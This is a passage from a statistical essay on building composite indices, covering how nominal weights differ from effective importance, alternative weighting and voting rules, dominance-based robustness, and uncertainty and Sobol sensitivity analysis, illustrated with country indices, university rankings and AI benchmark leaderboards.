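The ranking's main measure of teaching was the teacher–student ratio. Employers' opinions had half the nominal weight of that ratio but well over twice its importance. In the rival ranking from Shanghai, each component had a nominal weight of 10% or 20%, but every component's share of importance was between 14% and 19%.

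The 2009 HDI is a more extreme case. Life expectancy and income each had a weight of one third, adult literacy two ninths and school enrolment one ninth. Yet all four correlation ratios lay between 0.78 and 0.84, and enrolment counted as much as life expectancy. The components are correlated, so each ranks countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 HDI, with three equally weighted dimensions, had ratios between 0.84 and 0.90, so the dimensions' effective importance closely matched their nominal weights. An arithmetic mean of the same dimensions would have been just as balanced, so the geometric mean doesn't explain the match.

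The worst mismatch was in the Sustainable Society Index, which covers 151 countries. Its components "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" had equal nominal weights of two sevenths, but their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06. Countries that score high on some of the index's components tend to score low on others. The developers discussed the problem with Paruolo and colleagues, who found the 2010 edition much improved.

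A high correlation ratio is harder to interpret than a low one. The ratio measures how well a component predicts the index, and a component can do that with hardly any weight of its own. For example, the number of cars per head would probably predict the HDI quite well, although it isn't in the formula. A low ratio for a component with a large nominal weight is a much clearer warning.

### Choosing weights to get a wanted importance

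It is often impossible to choose weights that give each component the importance the builder wants. Suppose two components correlate at 0.9 and the builder wants the first to be twice as important as the second. Even if the first gets 100% of the weight, making it identical to the index, the second still predicts 0.9² = 81% of the index's variance.

Paruolo and colleagues derived an exact solution for the weights that would give each component its stated importance when all the relationships are linear. They applied it to five indices. Positive weights could do this only for the Sustainable Society Index, where the weight of "sustainable world" would have had to rise from 29% to 41% and that of "sustainable use of resources" to fall from 29% to 16%. The other four indices, including both university rankings, needed at least one negative weight, which in a ranking would lower a university's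 score when it improved on that component.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the method to curved relationships. Their program computes each component's share of the total importance under a given set of weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared differences from the target shares. They also split each correlation ratio into the component's own part and a part due to its correlation with the other components. To find the component's own part, they predict the component from all the others and measure how much of the index's variance the prediction error explains. In the two-component example with a correlation of 0.8, the second component's 75% consists of about 1.5% of its own and 73.5% from its correlation with the first.

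The method worked well on the Water Retention Index, which rates how well land in 4,789 European river basins holds water. Its five components correlate only weakly. With equal weights, slope was three times as important as groundwater. Weights ranging from 10% to 29% made all five components equally important.

The program that calculates weights to match each component's intended importance worked badly on the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's builders wanted reporting practices to count for 40% and three other components, including safeguards, for 20% each. Reporting actually had 30% of the importance and safeguards had 28%. To hit the targets, the program gave reporting a weight of 130% and safeguards a weight of −46%. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the program put nearly all the weight on reporting.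 The resulting index still missed the targets, and South Africa fell 31 places.

The Good Country Index, which rates countries' contributions to the rest of the world, shows a deeper flaw in the correlation ratio, which ignores the direction of a relationship. The index averages countries' ranks on seven components, so the components have practically equal spreads and only their correlations make their importance unequal. "International peace and security" correlates negatively with the other six and had only 2% of the importance instead of a seventh. The best non-negative weights raised its share to 5.5% while giving it a weight of about zero. With so little weight, countries that contribute more to peace would tend to score *lower* on the index, and the correlation ratio counts this negative relationship as importance too.

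Becker and colleagues don't guarantee that the search will find a solution, or that there is only one. They recommend using the optimised weights as a diagnostic rather than adopting them blindly, which seems right. The developers of the Global Innovation Index have used a simpler version since 2012. They multiply components by 0.5 or 1 to balance their influence, which is easy to explain to readers.

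### Where fixed weights come from

A price index can take its weights from household spending, and some methods let every subject have its own weights. Everyone else has to settle on one fixed set. The OECD compared several ways of doing so on 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index. The data are the same in every column:

| Component | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Expert budget | Analytic hierarchy process |
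|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 13% | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Royalties | 13% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Internet | 13% | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Technology exports | 13% | 6% | 18% | 21% |
| Telephones | 13% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Electricity | 13% | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Schooling | 13% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| University enrolment | 13% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| **Rank of Finland** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rank of South Korea** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
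| **Rank of the Netherlands** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| **Rank of Norway** | 12 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

Finland ranks first under every method, but Norway's rank varies by seven places. South Korea gets its best rank in the last column because that method puts 46% of the weight on exports and university enrolment, where Korea is strong.

Most composites use equal weights. This assumes that every component is worth the same, and it can hide that the builders had no evidence for choosing weights or couldn't agree on them. A topic's weight then depends on how many indicators the builders divide it into. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index of 166 equally weighted indicators, in which the environment counts for 34% because 57 of the indicators are environmental. Artificial Analysis avoids this by fixing the weight of each category, so adding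 a coding test wouldn't increase the weight of coding.

In a budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the builder averages the results. The method is quick and easy to understand, but it assumes that the panel represents the whole subject. The OECD says a biodiversity index needs experts in biodiversity, not in birds. A panel of programmers would probably give too much weight to coding tests. Experts may also give points to whatever needs urgent attention instead of what matters most, and they find the task hard with more than about ten or twelve components.

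In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare components two at a time, saying which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The weights come from the main eigenvector of the table of answers, which best fits all the comparisons together. Because the experts make more comparisons than strictly necessary, the builder can check whether they contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But eight components require 28 comparisons, and ten require 45. Experts can also be consistent without having the right values, and a different panel may produce different weights.

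Opinion polls can base the weights on the public's values, which arguably matter more than experts' values in a quality-of-life index. Pollsters usually ask how concerned people are about each issue, because dividing 100 points among the issues is harder. But concern is a poor substitute for importance, since people with safe drinking water may hardly worry about it. The OECD's Better Life Index asks people to rate the importance of each dimension of life directly, but *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* points out that this importance varies from person to person. Averaging the ratings can therefore produce weights that match nobody's views.

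Principal components analysis and the related factor analysis take weights from the correlations in the data. They look for a few combinations of components that capture most of the variation among the subjects. This can reduce overlap between components, but it assumes that the pattern of variation reflects value. In the dean's example, teaching and administration correlate with each other but not with publications, so the first principal component gives them half the weight each and gives publications none. Those correlations have nothing to do with whether a university should care about research.

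The dean could bring publications back by keeping a second principal component, but the data don't determine how many principal components to keep, so the dean has to choose. The weights also depend on the technique used to extract the factors. In the OECD's example, university enrolment gets a weight of 16% with one standard technique and 2% with another. If the index's components don't correlate at all, the method can't produce weights.

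Other statistical methods give less weight to components that correlate with the others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rate 158 AI benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how widely the developers of capable models report them. To combine the three ratings, they use one such method, CRITIC, which also gives more weight to components that vary more. It produced weights of 33%, 36% and 32%, so equal weights would have worked almost as well. The index still depends on human judgement, although Zhu and colleagues say that their automated weighting eliminates subjective bias. They decided which three qualities make a benchmark healthy, and someone has to choose between a method that rewards correlation and one that penalises it.

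As a compromise between expert judgment and statistics, *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* proposes weights that separate the subjects as sharply as possible while staying between a minimum and a maximum set by experts. These limits prevent the data from removing a component that the experts consider essential. But the weights still depend partly on how much subjects differ on each component, and a larger difference doesn't make a component more valuable.

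### Saturated and overlapping AI tests

Scores are much more spread out on some AI benchmarks than on others. Zhu and colleagues report that the middle 80% of models span 64 points on Tau2-bench-Telecom, a customer service test, but only 14 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The spread of scores on a single test can also shrink sharply as models improve.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives scores for 18 models, three of them in two settings, which makes 21 entries. Two of its tests are HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems, and GAIA, which consists of assistant tasks that often need web searches and other tools. The scores are from July 2025, so they say little about current models, but they illustrate saturation well. Suppose an index is the plain average of the two tests:

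| | HumanEval | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation, all 21 entries | 7.2 points | 18.5 points |
| Index variance predicted, all 21 entries | 65% | 95% |
| Standard deviation, top seven on HumanEval | 0.3 points | 18.1 points |
| Index variance predicted, top seven on HumanEval | under 1% | over 99% |

The top seven models scored between 97.6% and 98.2% on HumanEval, but between 8.5% and 61.2% on GAIA. HumanEval still helps separate strong models from weak ones, but GAIA alone determines the order of the top seven. Models that are equally good at short programs should get equal credit for them, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But readers who see that programming is half the index may wrongly think it helps explain the order of the leaders.

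A harder programming test would be a better remedy than raising HumanEval's weight or standardising its scores among the leaders. Either change would make things worse by magnifying tiny differences in score. HumanEval has 164 problems, so scores of 97.6% and 98.2% differ by one correct answer, 160 against 161. If the builder divided HumanEval and GAIA scores by their standard deviations among these seven leaders, that one answer would count as much as about 36 points on GAIA.

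Overlap between tests causes the opposite error by giving a skill more weight than the builder intended. If two components measure the same thing, its real weight is the sum of theirs. For example, an index with equal weights for two similar coding tests and one science test is two-thirds coding. In the Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science belong to different categories, but both probably reward command-line skill. That skill would then affect 25% of the index, not just the 10% that Terminal-Bench 4.0 carries.

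Builders often treat a high correlation between two components as a sign of double counting, and drop one or reduce its weight. The OECD warns against doing this mechanically. In a European index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, but they could still be separate aspects of adopting technology. Correlations are probably even weaker evidence of double counting for AI, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. HumanEval and GAIA correlate at 0.64 over all 21 entries, but at only 0.06 among the top seven. Seven is a small sample, but the difference suggests that much of the overall correlation reflects general progress and not a shared skill. Builders also have to look at what the tasks require.

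Paruolo and colleagues advise builders to stop presenting nominal weights as importance and to publish a measure of importance alongside them. For a capability index, each test's nominal weight could appear next to its standard deviation and its correlation ratio, both for all models and for, say, the top twenty. The builder could add how far the ranks move without that test, since a test doesn't rate highly on this measure merely by correlating with the others. The builder could also list the tests that share a skill and explain who chose the weights and why. The figures would need updating with every major release, because a new group of leaders can saturate a test within months. Artificial Analysis could do this with little extra work, as it already runs every test itself.

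## Can subjects be ranked without fixed weights?

People who disagree about weights may still agree that one country or AI model is ahead of another. An index builder can therefore report only the comparisons that hold under every acceptable set of weights. The builder can also treat each component's ranking of the subjects as a vote, or score each subject with the weights that favor it most. None of these methods requires an agreed set of trade-offs, but the first leaves some pairs unranked, and the other two make a subject's position depend on which other subjects are included.

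### Comparisons that hold under all weights

One subject dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Suppose A and B have normalised scores aᵢ and bᵢ, and the weights wᵢ are never negative and add up to 1. A's lead in a weighted average is:

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

A scores at least as high as B under every set of weights if and only if A is at least as good on every component. When A is at least as good on all of them, no component adds more to B's score than to A's, so B can't be ahead. If A is behind on even one component, giving that component all the weight puts B ahead.

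Dominance doesn't depend on normalisation either. Taking the logarithm of income changes a country's income index, but it doesn't change which of two countries is richer.

Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, applied this test to the 2004 HDI, which still used an arithmetic mean. Of all the pairs among 177 countries, 69.7% had the same order under every set of weights. Among the top ten countries, only four of the 45 pairs did. Two pairs with the same difference in HDI show how much the overall score can hide:

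| Country | Health | Education | Income | HDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.925 | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Sweden | 0.922 | 0.982 | 0.949 | 0.951 |
| Ireland | 0.882 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Canada | 0.919 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.950 |

Australia is ahead of Sweden on all three dimensions, so no weights can reverse their order. Canada is ahead of Ireland on health, and it overtakes Ireland overall if health gets slightly more than 43% of the weight and the other two dimensions share the rest equally.

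### Limits on the weights

Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that putting all of an index's weight on one component defeats the purpose of combining several. They suggest that people first agree on a minimum and a maximum weight for each component.

This is easy to check because A's lead is a weighted sum, so it is always smallest at one of the corners of the permitted range. If each of three weights has to lie between 25% and 50%, there are three corners, each with one weight at 50% and the other two at 25%. If A is ahead at all three, it is ahead under every permitted set of weights.

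With these limits, the share of HDI pairs with a settled order rises from 69.7% to about 92%. Among the top ten countries, the number of settled pairs rises from four to 20 out of 45. Foster and colleagues also measure how far the weights can move from their starting values before a pair's order can change. If A leads by d at the starting weights and B's largest lead on any component is g, moving the weights a fraction r of the way towards that component alone changes A's lead to (1 − r)d − rg, which reaches zero at r = d / (d + g). Ireland's lead over Canada holds for moves of up to about 14%. Iceland's lead over the United States holds for moves of up to 28%, enough to pass the test with limits of 1/4 and 1/2, although the United States has the higher income. Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, studies whole rankings instead of pairs and measures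 how quickly the possible rankings diverge as the limits widen.

The HDI is unusually robust. In an earlier version of *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) found that only 6.5% of pairs kept the same order under all weights in the Index of Economic Freedom, which has ten components. For the Environmental Performance Index, the figure was 47.4% when they grouped its data into two components, 4.2% with six and 1.5% with ten. Fewer pairs keep their order as components are added because the lower-ranked subject has more chances to lead on at least one.

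*Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) explains that correlation between components raises the share of country pairs in which one country dominates the other, meaning it scores higher on every component. If three components were unrelated, that share would be only a quarter. It is far higher for the HDI because its components tend to rise together.

For AI models, strict dominance can fail over a trivial difference. In the earlier comparison of four models from 2025 on GPQA Diamond, SWE-Bench Verified and MathArena Apex, Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.8 points more than GPT-5.1 on the first test and 22.4 more on the third. It doesn't dominate GPT-5.1, because it scored 0.1 points less on SWE-Bench Verified, which is half of one of that test's 500 problems. A small minimum weight for each test solves this:

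| Pair | Minimum weight per test that settles the order |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro over Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed |
| GPT-5.1 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed |
| Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5.1 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.1 over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first under any weights that give each test at least 5%. The order of GPT-5.1 and Claude depends much more on the weights. A leaderboard could show this by giving such models a shared rank. With more tests, the limits on the weights would have to be tighter to fix the order of as many pairs, and the order of the closest pairs at the top would probably still depend on the weights chosen.

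### Components as voters

Builders who want a complete ranking can borrow from elections. Each component votes by ranking the subjects, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Ranks need no common scale, but the choice of rule can matter as much as a choice of weights. The OECD gives an example in which 21 components rank four countries, here called P, Q, R and S:

| Position | 3 components | 5 components | 7 components | 6 components |
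|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | P | P | Q | R |
| Second | Q | R | S | Q |
| Third | R | Q | R | S |
| Last | S | S | P | P |

P comes first on eight components, more than any other country, so it would win an ordinary election even though it comes last on the other 13. Two 18th-century French mathematicians, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, proposed rules that avoid this outcome but give different results.

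Borda's rule gives a country one point for every country below it in each ranking. Q wins with 44 points, ahead of R with 38, P with 24 and S with 20. Under Condorcet's rule, a country wins if it beats each of the others on a majority of components. R wins under this rule, beating Q by 11 to 10, P by 13 to 8 and S by 14 to 7.

A serious flaw of Borda's rule is that removing the last-placed model can change which model comes first. For example, three tests rank three models A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. If each test gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, B wins with 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, ahead of A with 3 × 2 = 6 and C with 2. If C is removed, A beats B by 3 to 2, though neither model's results have changed.

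This happens because the rule treats the number of models between two others as a sign of how far apart they are. C stands between B and A on the last two tests, so B gains two points on A each time, while A gains only one point on B on each of the first three. The OECD gives a more extreme example, in which removing the last of four countries reverses the order of the other three.

Condorcet's rule compares two models only by whether a majority of tests ranks one above the other, so removing a third model can't change the result between them. But the majorities may not form a ranking. Suppose one test ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A by 2 to 1. Whichever model the builder puts first, two of the three tests rank another model above it.

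### A non-compensatory rule

The OECD describes a rule by Munda and Nardo that extends Condorcet's approach to handle such cycles. For each ordered pair of subjects, the builder adds up the weights of the components on which the first does better, plus half the weight of any component on which they tie. This sum is the support for ranking the first subject above the second. The builder then adds up the support for every pair as ordered in each possible ranking, and chooses the ranking with the highest total.

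Condorcet's own example had 60 voters, with majorities of 33 to 27 for A over B, 42 to 18 for B over C, and 35 to 25 for C over A. The ranking B, C, A scores 42 + 27 + 35 = 104, and the next best, A, B, C, scores 33 + 25 + 42 = 100. The rule therefore puts B first, overriding the narrowest majority, which preferred A to B. The order of A and B still depends on C, because A would beat B if C were removed. The OECD reports that such reversals are less likely under this rule than under Borda's.

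This method still uses weights, but as votes rather than rates of exchange. A component with 20% of the weight has 20% of the votes however widely its scores vary, which removes one reason nominal weights can mislead. Correlation can still make them misleading, because two tests of the same skill will usually rank the same subject higher. The OECD also warns against giving any component more than half the weight, because it would then decide every comparison by itself.

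The rule is non-compensatory because a large lead on one component counts no more than a tiny one, so it can't make up for losses elsewhere. In the Technology Achievement Index, Norway rises from 12th under a weighted average to 6th under this rule, while Finland falls from first to third. For AI, the obvious problem is saturated tests. A model with 161 correct answers on HumanEval would win the test's whole vote against a model with 160. Counting differences within the margin of error as ties would help.

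The number of possible rankings also grows quickly, from 3.6 million for 10 subjects to more than two quintillion for 20. For a long list of models, the builder therefore needs an algorithm that doesn't check every ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer voting rule can remove all these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this around 1950 for any rule that has only rankings to work with, when there are at least three subjects and the voters may rank them in any way. Such a rule can't always produce an overall ranking that meets all of these conditions:

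- If every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B.
- No single test decides every comparison.

Borda's rule breaks the second condition. Simple majority voting satisfies it, but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. An average of scores with fixed goalposts avoids the difficulty because it uses more information than ranks, and adding C can't change the order of A and B. But the builder has to decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another, a judgement that voting was supposed to avoid.

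### Leaderboards that use win rates

Several AI leaderboards have ranked models by their mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another model, averaged over the tests. HELM, a set of evaluations from Stanford University, is a prominent example. Without ties, this method is equivalent to Borda's rule, since a model's Borda points on a test are the number of opponents it beats. In the five-test example, B's mean win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. Without C, A's stays at 60% but B's drops to 40%.

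Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how easily this happens on 11 leaderboards that use win rates. They ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the remaining models for the group whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the top-fifth list. Seven of the 11 leaderboards covered 26 image generators each, so that list had only about five models, and half its length was two places. Because the search looked for the worst case, ordinary releases should usually change the order less.

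Zhang and Hardt also studied seven benchmarks that average scores. There they replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that test without changing their expected order. In effect, this lowers the test's weight. They again searched for the worst combination:

| | SuperGLUE | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between tests (0 = identical rankings, 1 = random) | 0.13 | 0.82 |
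| Share of model pairs that changed order | 12% | 54% |
| Largest move, as a share of the list | 33% | 86% |

SuperGLUE consists of similar language tasks, while the Open LLM Leaderboard combined mathematics, science questions and common sense. Even when at least half of the answers on every test stayed unchanged, so that no test could lose more than half its weight, at least one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move 45% of the way along the ranking.

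Across the benchmarks, rankings were less stable when tests disagreed more, and Zhang and Hardt conclude that there is a trade-off between diversity and stability. Foster and colleagues found the same pattern in country indices. If all the tests agree, one model in every pair dominates the other and neither the weights nor the other models affect their order, but the extra tests add little information about that order. The Open LLM figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of several thousand models. Models with similar scores change places easily, and tests disagree more about their order.

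*When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) compares Borda's rule with six other ways of combining metrics for systems that fill in missing facts in databases. Gul and Bhat removed models one at a time and in whole families, and found that averaging z-scores gave the best balance across five tests of reliability. All their metrics summarise the same lists of predictions, so the results may not carry over to an index that combines coding with physics. A z-score also depends on which models are in the pool.

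A leaderboard could make win rates more stable by comparing new models with a fixed panel of older ones. Adding a model wouldn't then change any other model's score. But the panel would act as a kind of goalpost, and it would become outdated in the same way. Once new models beat the whole panel on every test, they would all have a win rate of 100%.

### The benefit of the doubt

The remaining method lets every subject have its own weights. For a subject o with normalised scores xᵢₒ, the builder solves a linear programme, meaning a search for the highest value of a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums:

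- Maximise w₁x₁ₒ + w₂x₂ₒ + … + wₙxₙₒ
- Keep w₁x₁ⱼ + w₂x₂ⱼ + … + wₙxₙⱼ at or below 1 for every subject j
- Allow no negative weights

For each subject, the builder chooses the weights that give it the highest score within set limits, including a cap on every subject's score. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because the cap sets the scale. Economists introduced this method, called the benefit of the doubt, in 1991 to compare countries' economic performance. A government with a low score can't blame the weights, since no other weights within the same limits would have given it a higher score. The OECD considers the method a reasonable second best when nobody knows a country's true priorities.

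The four invented models from the section on normalisation show how it works, with D again arriving last.

| Model | Coding | Science | Score before D | Score after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| D | 80% | 55% | – | 1.00 |

Before D is added, A and B tie for first place because A is best at coding and B is best at science. After D is added, the three older models, A, B and C, each score highest with zero weight on coding, where D is furthest ahead. B then scores 50 / 55 = 0.91 and A scores 40 / 55 = 0.73, so they are no longer tied, and coding ability no longer affects the scores of A, B and C.

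Any subject that leads on a single component gets a perfect score of 1. On the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro would tie for first because of its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The leaders also stay at 1 however much they improve, so the method can't show progress at the frontier unless the builder compares them with an outside standard.

*The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) uses the benefit-of-the-doubt method to rate how well organisations spend money on AI. (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge.) Wong, Das and Dhami all work at Yasu, which offers tools for managing AI costs. The index's three components are how often an organisation reuses text that a model has already processed, how many times it reuses what it stores, and how little it relies on expensive models.

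Seven of the 39 organisations got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all their weight on one component. An organisation could get a perfect score by using the smallest share of expensive models, even if its work needed them. The rank correlation between the benefit-of-the-doubt index and an equally weighted one was only 0.14. One organisation fell from 8th with equal weights to 32nd with the benefit of the doubt, while another rose from 34th to 2nd. The weights matter far more here than in the HDI because the three components hardly agree, and two of the three correlations between them are negative.

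To reduce the influence of outliers, Wong and colleagues compare each organisation with 15 randomly chosen peers, repeat this 500 times and average the scores. The rank correlation with the equal-weight ranking rises to 0.54, and the two organisations end up 8th and 10th. An organisation can now score above 1 if it beats most of its random groups. This separates the leaders, but the published score is capped at 100, and 13 organisations reach that cap, up from seven.

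Limiting the weights is a more direct way to prevent zero weights. The OECD describes a version that limits each component's share of a subject's final score. In the example with D, if each test has to supply at least 10% of a model's score, B stays ahead of A by 0.72 to 0.70. If the minimum is 20%, A is ahead by 0.67 to 0.60. The builder no longer has to choose the weights but still has to choose the minimum, which in this example determines whether A or B ranks higher.

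## How much does a ranking depend on its builders' choices?

Besides setting weights, the builders of an index decide which components to include, how to fill gaps in the data, how to normalise and which average to use. Other careful builders would make some of these choices differently. Uncertainty analysis recomputes the index under many combinations of defensible choices to see how far each subject's rank moves. Sensitivity analysis then shows which choices cause the movement.

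Michaela Saisana, Andrea Saltelli and Stefano Tarantola of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposed this way of testing composites in a 2005 article. They also helped write the OECD handbook, which explains the method and applies it to the Technology Achievement Index.

### Recomputing an index thousands of times

Uncertainty analysis is usually a Monte Carlo experiment, which means that it draws its inputs at random many times over:

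1. List the choices that a reasonable builder could have made differently.
2. For each choice, list the defensible alternatives and decide how often to draw each one.
3. Draw one alternative for every choice.
4. Compute the whole index with those alternatives and record every subject's rank.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results settle down, often after thousands of draws.
6. Report each subject's median rank and an interval, such as the one that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.

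The OECD applied this to the top 23 countries in the Technology Achievement Index, which had complete data. It varied five choices:

| Choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| Components | all eight, or leave out any one of them |
| Normalisation | min-max, z-scores or none |
| Aggregation | arithmetic mean, geometric mean or the non-compensatory voting rule |
| Weighting method | budget allocation, analytic hierarchy process or benefit of the doubt |
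| Expert | any one of 20, whose judgements supply the weights |

On average, a country moved almost three places from its original rank. With the non-compensatory rule, the average move among the 23 countries was as large as nine places in some draws. Countries in the middle of the ranking moved more than those at the top or bottom. The OECD concluded that if experts disagreed this much about how to build the index, it would not be a robust measure of technological achievement.

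### Why changing one choice at a time is not enough

It would be simpler to start from the published index, change one choice, note the effect, put it back and change the next. But two changes can have an effect together that neither has alone. The comparison of four AI models from 2025 in the section on averages contains a real example. Suppose a builder starts with the arithmetic mean of GPQA Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, and considers two changes, which are switching to the geometric mean and adding MathArena Apex. GPT-5.1's rank would be:

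| | Without MathArena Apex | With MathArena Apex |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2nd | 2nd |
| Geometric mean | 2nd | 3rd |

Neither change alone affects GPT-5.1's rank, so a builder who tested them separately would call the rank robust. Making both changes moves the model down one place, an effect statisticians call an interaction. The model drops because its score of only 1% on Apex strongly affects its geometric mean.

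Sobol indices measure the effect of each choice with and without its interactions with other choices. Let Y be the result of interest, such as a country's rank, and Xᵢ one of the builder's choices. V stands for variance and E for an average.

- First-order index: Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)
- Total-effect index: Tᵢ = E(V(Y | all choices except Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

The first-order index of a choice is the fraction by which the variance of the result would fall, on average, if the builders settled that choice and left the others open. It has the same formula as the correlation ratio, with a builder's choice in place of a component. The total-effect index is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the builders settled all the other choices. It includes every interaction that involves the choice.

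In the example, GPT-5.1's rank is 2, 2, 2 or 3. If all four cases are equally likely, the variance is 0.1875. The average rank is 2 under the arithmetic mean and 2.5 under the geometric mean, and the variance of these two averages is 0.0625. The first-order index of the choice of mean is therefore 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third. By symmetry, the choice of tests also has a first-order index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two choices. This interaction counts towards both total effects, so each is two thirds.

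Builders who have time to settle only one disputed choice should settle the one with the highest first-order index. They can ignore a choice only if its total-effect index is about zero. With k choices, estimating both sets of indices takes n(k + 2) computations of the composite, where n is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Five choices and an n of 1,000 require 7,000 computations, which is easy for a weighted average.

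### Which choices mattered in the technology index

The OECD computed Sobol indices for the average number of places that countries moved. It then repeated the analysis for 72 countries, always using the arithmetic mean and varying the treatment of missing data instead.

| Choice | First-order, three ways of aggregating | Total effect, three ways of aggregating | First-order, arithmetic mean only | Total effect, arithmetic mean only |
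|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | – | – | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Normalisation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Leaving out a component | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Aggregation | 0.25 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Weighting method | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

When the aggregation method varied, the first-order indices added up to 0.50, so interactions caused the other half of the variance. The weighting method accounted for 4% of the variance by itself and 33% when its interactions were included. The Netherlands ranked about 6th under the geometric mean with budget-allocation weights and about 16th under the non-compensatory rule with weights from the analytic hierarchy process.

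Some of the interaction comes from how the OECD set up the experiment. The benefit-of-the-doubt method doesn't use expert judgments, so the choice of expert matters only when the draw selects one of the other two weighting methods. This guarantees an interaction between the choice of expert and the choice of weighting method, and probably explains much of the gap between their first-order and total effects.

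The ranking was much more stable when the OECD used only the arithmetic mean. The OECD therefore advises builders to agree on an aggregation method before they argue about anything else. This is sensible, but agreement only removes one source of disagreement from the calculation and doesn't make the arithmetic mean correct.

Normalisation hardly mattered in either experiment. The *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers 185 economies, reports a similar result. In 1,000 simulations with different weights, data errors and normalisation methods, the weights caused 83% of the uncertainty in ranks, data errors 16% and normalisation less than 1%. But the list of countries was fixed, so these simulations couldn't detect the main danger of min-max scaling for AI, which is that adding a new model can reverse the order of two older ones.

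The maritime index also shows why a very high rank correlation can be misleading for a long list, where many individual ranks can still be unreliable. The simulated rankings had an average correlation of 0.997 with the published one. For n subjects and a rank correlation of ρ, the typical (root-mean-square) move is √((1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6). With 185 economies and a correlation of 0.997, that is about four places. Every simulation had a correlation above 0.95, at which the typical move would be about 17 places.

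### University rankings and an index of AI governance

In *Rickety numbers*, Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) tested the two best-known university rankings of the 2000s, the Shanghai ranking and the one from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. They left out components one at a time, tried four sets of weights, and combined the components by adding, by multiplying or by Borda's rule. They found that neither ranking supported sound conclusions about single universities, or about how countries compare in their number of top universities. Comparisons between large regions, such as Europe, the United States and China, were more robust.

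A large group's position is probably more robust than the rank of any one member, because some of the members' moves cancel out. If a change of weights pushes one European university out of the top group, it may bring another one in. The same should apply to AI, where the best closed models could stay ahead of the best open ones even if a change of weights reorders the models within each group.

A recent example covers government policy on AI. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, rank 135 countries on AI policy, the involvement of civil society, and enabling conditions such as data protection. These three pillars have weights of 60%, 10% and 30%. Independent auditors used an adapted version of a JRC tool to compute 47 alternative rankings:

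| Alternatives | Number of rankings |
|---|---|
| Seven normalisation methods × three sets of weights × arithmetic or geometric mean | 42 |
| Median ranks, average ranks and two versions of Borda's rule | 4 |
| Copeland's rule, which compares countries in pairs | 1 |

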